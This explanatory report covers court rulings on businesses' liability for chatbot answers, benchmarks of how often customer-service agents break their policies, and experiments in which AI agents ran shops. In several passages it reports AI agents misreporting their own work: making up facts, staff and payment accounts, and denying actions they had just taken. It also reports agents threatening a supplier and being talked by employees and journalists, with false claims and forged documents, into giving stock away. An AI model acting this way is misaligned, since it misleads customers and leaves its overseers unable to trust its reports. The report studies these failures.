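A German court rejected that argument on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and booked appointments. When asked, the chatbot said that the company's two managing directors, known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither man had the qualification. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany.

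A consumer association sued Aesthetify in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm under the law against misleading commercial practices. Aesthetify replied that its chatbot worked autonomously and that the supplier had given it only accurate material from the company's website. The court still held that the chatbot's false answers were the company's own conduct, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. After the complaint, Aesthetify had quickly stopped the false answers by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The court took this as proof that the company controlled what its chatbot told people.

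Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The judges knew of no evidence for this and thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, because they expect computers to make fewer mistakes. They added, reasonably, that a company would be unlikely to install a chatbot if it believed its customers distrusted them.

The association did not have to show that any patient had lost money, and the court did not have to find that the company had been careless. The court said it would have found carelessness if that had been required, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company should have tested that question before launch. It ordered the company to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. It did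 not decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

The judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The judgment comes from a much higher court than the tribunal in Moffatt, but it concerned an order to stop, so it didn't settle whether a misled patient could have claimed damages.

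Two weeks later a Munich court, in LG München I (2026), held a search engine's operator directly liable for false statements about businesses in its AI-generated overviews. It treated the overviews as the operator's own content rather than as search results. The injured parties were companies described in the overviews, not customers who had relied on a merchant's terms.

Courts in many other countries have not yet ruled on the question. In June 2026 DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States. However, a California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or partly someone else's fault. South Africa had no reported case in October, but Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective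 on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, expect its courts to find the reasoning in Moffatt persuasive.

### Contracts made by software

Lawmakers settled long ago that a contract can exist even if no one at the business saw it. In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a human customer or another program even if no individual knew the terms. According to the drafters' commentary, the program is a tool, and the person who uses a tool is responsible for its results.

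The act therefore removes one possible defence, that nobody at Larkfield ever agreed to anything. Ordinary contract law still determines whether a particular chat message was an offer and what its terms were. The act's special rule on errors protects the human party, such as a customer who types 100 instead of 10 and gets no chance to correct it. A business whose own software made the mistake has to rely on other law.

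The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it *and* the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

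Both conditions have to hold, and that would distinguish two of the disputes already described. The British shop's customer spent an hour coaxing an 80% discount out of its chatbot, so he must have known that the shop did not expect it. Ana would have no reason to think that Larkfield did not expect a $50 credit, since customers don't know about the $20 limit. The first condition may also get harder for businesses to meet, because anyone who installs a language model today has had ample warning that it sometimes invents things.

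Finding out what somebody knew is difficult when software acted for both sides. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had made trading programs deal at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the deals, arguing that they rested on a mistake. No person had known of the prices when the programs traded, so the court examined what the programmer of the seller's software had known when he wrote it. He had not been trying to exploit such a mistake, and the exchange lost. A shop's chatbot normally deals with a human customer, whose knowledge a court can examine directly.

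### When the business can refuse

A customer can't hold a business to an offer the customer knew was a mistake. In 2003 a Singapore online shop listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66. Six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the shop's system confirmed the orders automatically. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall.com*, the courts refused to enforce the sales because the buyers had known the price was wrong. A business has a much weaker case when the price is merely generous. Shops do give 25% off, so a customer who is offered that discount without pushing for it has little reason to doubt it.

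The British customer's conduct after the chat also counts against him. According to Hinojosa, when the shop's checkout refused the code, he paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments on his order. By then he had a plain sign that the shop's systems did not recognise the discount. The refusal doesn't prove that no contract existed, but it weakens any claim that he believed he had one.

Disclaimers are less reliable than businesses may hope. Warnings helped the developer in Hangzhou, which offered answers on every subject. They would do less for a shop that invites customers to ask its agent about returns and then disowns the reply. Hinojosa argues that courts should not let boilerplate defeat the trust that the business itself invited, and consumer law in many countries lets courts strike out unfair terms. A specific notice probably stands a better chance than a general one. A Larkfield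 customer who reads "This assistant may make mistakes" cannot tell which answers to doubt. If she reads "Credits above $20 are valid only after a manager confirms them by email", she knows what the agent cannot promise and could hardly claim afterwards that Larkfield had made it seem authorised to promise it.

Customers also have to prove what the agent told them and, for misrepresentation, that it changed what they did. Moffatt had a screenshot and had booked the first flight on the day of the chat. A customer who asks about returns only after buying can't claim that the answer persuaded her to buy. The Cursor users who cancelled over an invented rule about devices would also have struggled, because they would have had to put a figure on their loss.

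If Larkfield's agent wrongly tells a customer on day 25 that she is too late for a refund, the published terms still entitle her to the $80. Larkfield could hardly reject her claim as late if she learned of the error only on day 35. But she has to discover the error first, and few people would go to a tribunal over $80, so she may well lose the money even though the business is plainly liable.

### Should liability depend on fault?

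Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They argue that a company would be responsible for the errors of human writers or sales staff, and that excusing it when a machine does the job would reward companies for replacing people with something less reliable. They accept that some AI services would then become too expensive to run. Hinojosa reaches a similar position by considering who should bear the risk. The business chooses the chatbot, writes its instructions and can monitor it, while the customer can do none of this.

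Treating a chatbot like a human employee would not make the business liable for everything it says. An employer can avoid being bound by an employee's promise if the customer had no reason to think the employee was authorized to make it, and the same limit would apply to a chatbot.

The main argument for a fault standard comes from the Hangzhou court, which reasoned that a developer can't foresee every question users will ask a general assistant, and that making it pay for every error would burden it heavily and hold back innovation. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that courts should ask whether the provider met its duty of care, considering among other things how the content might affect users' rights. 法治日报's *人工智能不能成商家避责"挡箭牌"* (2026), a comment piece by Ma Shujuan in a Chinese legal newspaper, takes a middle position on merchants. It argues that customers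 should check important answers through another official channel, because the technology is still immature, but that merchants must control what they deploy and may not use it to avoid responsibility.

The argument from unpredictable questions is strong for a general assistant but weak for a shop like Larkfield, whose customers mostly ask about its prices, deliveries and returns. Larkfield knows the answers or can look them up. Ma's advice is prudent for anybody about to spend a lot of money, but making it a legal duty would defeat the purpose of the chat window, and Rivers rejected such a duty in Moffatt's case.

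The effect of a fault standard also depends heavily on who has to prove fault. A customer can't inspect the prompt, the retrieval software or the tests that the business ran before launch. Rivers dealt with this by counting Air Canada's lack of evidence against the airline, and DLA Piper reads Moffatt and the Hamm judgment together as coming close to strict liability in effect. A business that had produced good test records might have fared better before Rivers. Those records would not have helped against a contract claim, because a seller must keep a binding promise however careful it was.

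The business may then try to recover its loss from someone else. *AI Agents and the Law* notes that a human agent who overspends the principal's money can be made to cover the difference. A language model has no money to do this. Larkfield could seek payment from the company that supplied its agent, but whether it recovers anything will depend mainly on their contract. In the meantime, Larkfield's customers can still claim from Larkfield.

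## How often do agents break the policies they are given?

The best agents fail about one in five tasks in a standard test of airline customer service. A stricter test also checked the steps an agent must take along the way, and seven language models did everything required in only about one in seven conversations. Both tests used simulated customers, because few businesses publish how often their agents make mistakes with real ones.

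### Testing with a simulated customer

The usual method for measuring this comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a database of invented customers and orders. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced.

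Larkfield could test its agent on Ana's request this way. Following hidden instructions, the simulated Ana would ask for a refund on the speaker and $50 in credit, and would accept a referral to a manager. The correct final database would contain an $80 refund and a request in the manager's queue, but no credit. The agent could word its replies in any way, and nobody would have to read them to score the test.

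The method only works if each task has a single right outcome, so the instructions have to settle the customer's preferences in advance. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must leave the right database behind *and* mention $54.04 and $41.64 in its messages. (Cao's loopholes were cases where the airline policy allowed more than one outcome after all.)

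τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail conversations in which GPT-4o was at fault. In 55% of them, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information, such as a wrong total. In 25% it made the wrong decision under the rules, and in 19% it completed only part of a request.

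They also ran the test without the policy document. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, but its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of its retail successes therefore needed only common sense, since shops tend to have similar rules about returns. A good retail score was weak evidence that the agent would follow an unusual rule, such as Larkfield's refusal to refund opened headphones.

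### The scores in late 2026

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to telecoms tasks in which the customer also has to act. For example, an agent may need the customer to turn off airplane mode, which the simulated customer can do on a simulated phone. Agents scored about 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves.

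Newer models do better on all three sets of tasks. The recent retail and telecoms scores below come from *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom*, two lists on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The airline score comes from the *τ²-Bench* leaderboard on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models and tests those models continuously.

| Tasks | Best score at first | Best recent score |
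|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 91.9% (Claude Opus 4.6, by May 2026) |
| Airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 80.0% (GPT-5.1, as of 20 November 2026) |
| Telecoms | 49% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025) | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6, by May 2026) |

These gains are only approximate, because the tests have changed. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that a March 2026 release revised some retail and airline tasks but kept the old task numbers. The release also added statements about the conversation to some retail tasks, for a language model to check. According to OpenRouter, scores also depend on which model plays the customer.

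In OpenRouter's list of airline scores, the top 39 of 141 entries all lie between 75% and 80%. If dozens of quite different models score nearly the same, some of the remaining failures are probably caused by faults in the test. For example, one check searches the agent's messages for the exact string "23553", so an agent that tells the customer "$23,552.50" fails. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japanese, reports that the original still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right answer.

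Other faults raise the scores. When the agent should refuse a request, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent that ignores the customer also passes. A score of 80% is therefore a rough guide to how well these agents follow the airline's policy.

Agents score lower on harder tests. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a way to generate new τ²-bench tasks, and models with nearly perfect scores on the old tasks did worse on the new ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in simulated business systems, and the best of sixteen entries, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 83.6% of them.

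In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench to test agents that have to search large collections of company documents, and agents that talk aloud. By Sierra's later figures, the best agents completed roughly 37% of the banking tasks, which require such searches. Agents also do worse in speech than in text. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% even with clear audio. Larkfield's agent, which chats by text and has four rules in its prompt, has an easier job than a bank's telephone agent that has to search hundreds of documents.

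### Succeeding every time

A single run can mislead because the same model may follow a policy in one run and break it in another. In one of OpenRouter's airline tasks, the customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-4o mini refused in one run but cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund in another.

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k to capture this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in *all* of k separate attempts. Testers run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate:

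pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes.

Suppose the agent handles Ana's request correctly in 6 of 8 attempts, a success rate of 75%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four of the eight attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain no failure. So pass^4, the estimated chance of four successes in a row, is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but the 75% is an estimate from only eight attempts, and powers of such an estimate are too high on average.

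Programmers often use a more forgiving measure called pass@k, which is the chance that *at least one* of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight attempts, pass@4 is 100%, since any four of them include a success. That is reasonable for code, because a programmer can test four versions and keep the one that works, but a customer gets only one.

If four customers make Ana's request in the same week, Larkfield's agent has only about a 21% chance of treating them all correctly. The expected number of mistakes is still one in four whichever measure Larkfield uses, but pass^k helps to show whether the mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of request.

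Two agents could each succeed 75% of the time and have different pass^4 scores. One might always handle returns, delivery questions and exchanges correctly and always get warranty claims wrong. If the four kinds of request are equally common, its pass^4 is 75%, and Larkfield can send warranty claims to a person. The other might fail a quarter of the time on every kind of request, which makes its pass^4 close to a third at best. Larkfield cannot safely leave any kind of request to it, and two customers with identical cases may get different answers.

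GPT-4o was between these extremes in 2024. It succeeded in over 60% of single retail attempts, but its pass^8, the rate at which it succeeded in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, that rate would have been only about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks dependably.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) divides reliability into four properties: consistency, robustness (whether the agent copes with rewording and technical faults), predictability (whether its confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does). The paper uses twelve measures across these properties. Its measure for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails,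 0.25 if it succeeds 75% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. One of their two benchmarks was τ-bench's airline set. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

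Over two years, new models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on the other benchmark, a set of general research tasks. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was worded differently. This is a practical problem for a shop, because customers word the same complaint in different ways.

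On τ-bench, newer models were generally better at rating their confidence higher when they succeeded than when they failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked for this rating at the end. Larkfield could use it to decide when to escalate, but would have to ask for it before the agent pays a refund. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

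### Right result, wrong procedure

An agent can break the policy and still leave the database in the correct final state, which makes the conversation a false pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, as the policy requires.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *CXBENCH* to count false passes. It has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The team drew 53 requirements from US regulatory materials and used companies' usual procedures as a guide to how staff carry them out. Seven models each attempted every task once, for 840 runs in total. Each run was graded separately on its result and its procedure. Software checked things like the order of steps, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's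 output) checked wording, such as whether the agent had made a promise it shouldn't have.

The agents reached the right result in 582 runs (69.29% of the total), but they also followed the whole procedure in only 116 (13.81% of the total). The other 466 were false passes, which made up 80% of the runs that a check of the result alone would have accepted.

| Sector | Right result | Right result and procedure |
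|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

In banking, agents do very well in the first column and very poorly in the second. One banking requirement comes from Regulation E, the US rules on electronic payments. When a customer reports an error orally and the bank wants written confirmation, the bank must say so at once and give an address to send it to. If the agent files the dispute correctly but leaves this out, the bank's records show no error, but the customer doesn't know that she still has to write a letter.

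In one insurance task, a customer needed a review of whether a car was a total loss. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, never checked whether the person reporting the claim had the authority to report it. It gave the required notices with its first draft of the request, but when it corrected the draft, it didn't properly connect the notices to the new version. The customer confirmed the corrected draft, the system submitted it, and the result was exactly right.

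The most frequent ordering failure that Yu and colleagues describe was also in insurance. Agents were supposed to read a summary of the customer's policy before checking the reporter's authority, but in 47 of the false passes they did not read it first. This rule comes from an insurer's workflow rather than the law, so breaking it is less serious than withholding a legal notice.

The 13.81% figure is strict because one failed item, however minor, fails the whole procedure. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the team turned regulations into tests. The result also depends heavily on the LLM judge, which alone rejected 329 of the 466 false passes, but an expert who reviewed 120 of the runs agreed with the judge on 88% of them and was slightly stricter overall. Dropping any one of the software's rules would have given each of the six stronger models at most six more fully correct runs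 out of 120, so no single odd rule explains the low scores.

Which model seems best depends on whether runs are judged only on the result or also on the procedure. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached the right result in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 also followed the procedure in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek in only 13.3%. GPT-5.4 reached the right result less often, in 64.2% of runs, yet did both in 20.8%. Many of these gaps could be chance, since only six of the 21 comparisons between models were statistically significant. Newer and stronger models may also do better than these seven.

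Older scores based on the final database may therefore include many false passes. Subtracting 80% would not correct them, because Yu and colleagues chose sectors where the law requires many notices and checks, and a shop has fewer such steps. Larkfield's agent could still get a false pass by refunding Ana without checking that she is the customer on the order, because the final database would look the same as if it had checked.

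### The software around the model

A business that deploys a model also chooses how the model receives the policy, which tools it has, and whether anything checks its actions. Balaji and colleagues tested one of these choices with their benchmark, JourneyBench, by comparing a single long prompt with an orchestrator that reveals the procedure one step at a time.

JourneyBench has 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecommunications. A language model wrote the procedures, and five contact-centre workers all had to approve each one. A conversation scores zero if the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of details, such as an account number, that the agent entered correctly.

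On average over the three sectors, GPT-4o scored 0.564 with the long prompt and 0.717 with the orchestrator. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with the orchestrator, which was higher than GPT-4o's score with the long prompt.

| Situation | One long prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

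The orchestrator helped only when something went wrong, so a business that tested only smooth conversations would have seen no reason to use it.

Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, varied the surrounding software, which engineers call the "harness", more widely in *The Harness Is the Model*. He invented a bank with a forty-section manual, based mostly on European law, and wrote 156 cases about matters such as refunds, loans and suspicious transfers. Four models each handled every case in five set-ups, which produced 3,120 conversations. Software, not an LLM judge, scored the agents' actions and messages for the main results. A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

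| Set-up | Correct, all four models | Correct, Qwen3.8 Flash Next |
|---|---|---|
| Software does the look-ups first, then the model decides | 90.5% | 91.7% |
| The model calls tools one by one, with the full manual in its prompt | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| The same, but the model must search for the manual's rules | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| The same with the full manual, plus a long customer history | 88.5% | 88.5% |
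| The same with the full manual, plus a reviewer that can block actions and messages | 92.1% | 93.6% |

The averages are close, but Qwen's score varied by 11.5 points depending on the set-up. Qwen was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score varied by no more than two points. Huyut tested whether the set-up affects models differently, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so this pattern is likely but not established. A business still has good reason to test the complete system it plans to use, and to repeat the test after changing any part.

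Searching for the rules led to violations mainly when the search failed. Agents broke the rules in 17.1% of conversations in which they had retrieved no relevant section, compared with 10.3% of the others. Using a second copy of the same model as a reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but it nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

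The agents had trouble with dates in every set-up. The manual let customers withdraw from a loan within 14 days, and the agents handled only 67% to 71% of these cases correctly. The reviewer didn't help, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way. Huyut had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models may count better. But Larkfield's 30-day rule needs the same arithmetic, which ordinary software does without error.

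In 26% of the 287 conversations with a violation, two LLM judges agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, it processed a late loan withdrawal and then told the customer that the deadline had passed, so anyone reading only the conversation would have concluded that it had followed the rule. When the model listed its actions before writing its message, it sometimes corrected its mistake about the dates only in the message, after the withdrawal was already on the list. Huyut's script may have encouraged these denials, because the customer's second message assumed a refusal.

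These results look far better than those from CXBENCH. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was tested in both studies, got everything right in 13.3% of Yu and colleagues' runs and in 85% to 93% of Huyut's cases, depending on the set-up. The tasks differed, but the gap is probably due mainly to what each study counted. Huyut looked for specific forbidden acts and missing actions, while Yu and colleagues also required notices, explanations and a particular order of work. Agents seem to be fairly good at avoiding what a manual clearly forbids and much worse at doing everything it requires.

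### From simulated customers to real ones

Simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations, and critical errors in 12%. In their telecoms tasks, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. Balaji and colleagues saw simulated customers invent information or end the conversation too early. The best agents fail only 8% of retail tasks, so errors this common could account for a good part of those failures.

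Even a flawless simulated customer would differ from a real one, because its instructions give it a clear goal that the agent can resolve by applying the policy. Real customers change their minds, misremember what they ordered, and ask about things no written policy covers. For example, a test based on Cursor's policies could hardly have included the unexplained logouts.

A benchmark score alone can't show whether an agent will do better or worse with real customers. Benchmark designers choose tasks hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, while many of Larkfield's customers just want to know where their parcel is. An agent that fails 20% of airline test tasks might fail in far fewer of an airline's everyday conversations, or in more if the airline's customers often have unusual problems.

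Field data could show how often agents break policies, but companies seldom release it. Balaji and colleagues report that simulated conversations scored 84% on a checklist used to assess real calls. They describe this as comparable with real calls, but they don't give the score for real calls or say how often their employer's agents go wrong on them. Airbnb's figure of 40% for issues resolved without a person doesn't measure errors either.

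Larkfield could measure its own error rate by having someone check a random sample of conversations against the policy document and the record of what the agent did. If 300 conversations contained no errors, Larkfield could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. At 10,000 conversations a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 mistakes. The sample has to come from all conversations, because complaints alone would miss errors that customers never noticed.

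## What happens when an agent may set prices and close deals?

An agent that can set prices can lose money without breaking any rule, because its principal has left pricing to it. The most detailed accounts of such agents come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests the safety of AI systems. Since 2025, the two companies have let agents run small shops with real goods and customers. Anthropic has also had agents trade its employees' belongings with one another.

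### A shop in an office lunchroom

Anthropic called its shop experiment Project Vend and reported on the first phase in June 2025. The shop, in the company's San Francisco office, was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves when Claudius asked.

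The customers were Anthropic's employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes. Others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty item that had become popular in the office. One employee asked why it offered staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but within days it was offering them again.

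Claudius also lost money when nobody was pressing it. It quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, so it sold some for less than it had paid. If Larkfield pays $65 for the speaker it sells at $80, a 25% discount cuts the price to $60 and loses $5 on every sale. An agent that doesn't know what Larkfield paid can't tell that it is losing money. Claudius also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up.

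On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which it could not do. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It stopped claiming to be a person only after it recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

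Anthropic suspected that the agent gave the discounts because models trained as helpful assistants tend to agree too easily, and because it lacked tools such as software for keeping track of customers.

Agents running on other models had similar trouble. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and had tried six language models. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1. When a customer asked to buy credit for later, it offered $50 of credit for $1. A second customer ordered a thousand of these, worth $50,000 in credit, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 price out of that credit, which left him with $49,000 to spend without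 having paid anything.

The same agent agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Then a customer asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent calculated that the orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and cancelled orders. It could evidently have done this calculation earlier, but nothing had prompted it to. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal got it to pursue that goal again.

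Andon Labs also found that in almost every deception it saw, the agent made something up to please a customer. When one of its staff asked an agent who made sure prices were fair, the agent invented a pricing team that it said reviewed every change, and on request it named the team's four members. In the reasoning it produced before its reply, the model had written that it had no names to give. In a vending simulation, an agent told customers it would issue refunds but never did, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026).

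### Better tools and an AI manager

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Its stock records now always showed what it had paid for each item. It also had a customer database, a web browser for checking suppliers' prices, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering goods. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

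Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery date before answering a request for a new product. In the first phase, it had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, its prices generally rose and its delivery times got longer, but customers got quotes that the shop could honour.

The business opened in New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results, steady profits began in October 2025. Some items were still badly priced, such as hats printed with the shop's name, which sold at a loss of about 50%.

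Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of the first, Claudius, partly to stop the discounts and giveaways. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a separate Slack channel. Cash declared that every financial decision needed its approval and that every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%.

| What customers received | Change after the manager arrived |
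|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Free items | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer but approved about eight times as many. If Larkfield's agent had referred Ana's request for $50 in credit to a manager with that record, she would have had about an eight-in-nine chance of getting the credit.

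The fall in discounts is less impressive than it looks because refunds replaced them, and a refund gives up the whole price rather than part of it. Suppose a shop sells everything for $10. Cutting the number of $2 discounts from 100 to 20 saves it $160, but raising the number of refunds from 10 to 30 costs it $200. These figures are invented, and Anthropic does not give the real sums, but it concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash, not because of it.

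### Why the procedure helped more than the manager

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and so had many of the same weaknesses. A model trained to be accommodating will often approve what another copy of itself has proposed. The two agents also sometimes spent hours overnight exchanging congratulatory messages about "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs found that agents were generally more grandiose with each other than with customers.

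A required price check doesn't depend on the model's character in this way. The model has to look up a figure it would otherwise guess, and a supplier charges the same however agreeable the agent is. Showing Claudius its purchase costs worked similarly. Neither measure prevented it from selling at a loss, because the price check was still an instruction in a prompt, but both gave the model the relevant number when it set the price.

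A supervisor built on the same model can still help. In Huyut's simulated bank, a second copy of the model cut rule violations by a third. But that reviewer could check each action against a manual, whereas Cash mostly had to judge whether a customer deserved a favour, and on such questions it and Claudius tended to agree. Clothius, the merchandise agent that Anthropic added, did better than Cash. Anthropic credits the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

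The evidence for ranking these changes is fairly weak, because Anthropic introduced new models, tools, prompts and agents in overlapping steps and had no unchanged shop for comparison. Its employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have reduced the discounts under any manager.

Both agents remained gullible. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone.

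### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal to test it on people outside the company. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes what followed. The newsroom first tried the older version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7. While only a handful of journalists could write to it, Claudius followed its rules strictly and refused to order a PlayStation. Then nearly 70 of them joined the channel and used persistent persuasion and false claims about company rules to get it to set every price to zero. It bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, gave them all away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red. It also told one journalist that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and a colleague found her looking for it.

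An approval step offers little protection when the approver wants to see what happens. At this stage Joanna Stern, the journalist who wrote the story, had to approve every purchase, so she presumably agreed to the PlayStation.

After a week the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius refused price cuts again. The journalists then produced false documents about who was in charge of the business. Claudius told Cash that this looked like fraud, and Cash at first demanded confirmation from the people named. But after the two agents talked it over, Cash accepted the documents and everything became free again. The agents had correctly identified the deception before they gave in, so better detection alone would not have stopped them from giving the stock away.

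Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that conversation had filled Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and crowded out its instructions. Anthropic's Logan Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions the company's customers use. The newsroom was trying to break the shop, so we can learn little about ordinary customers from its success rate. But a public web shop will also attract a few people who try to break it, and they will have more to gain than the newsroom did.

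### The shops of 2026

By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to an Andon Labs post summarised in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). In an earlier post, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company wrote that vending had become too easy for the models. In April 2026 it therefore put one agent in charge of a gift shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm.

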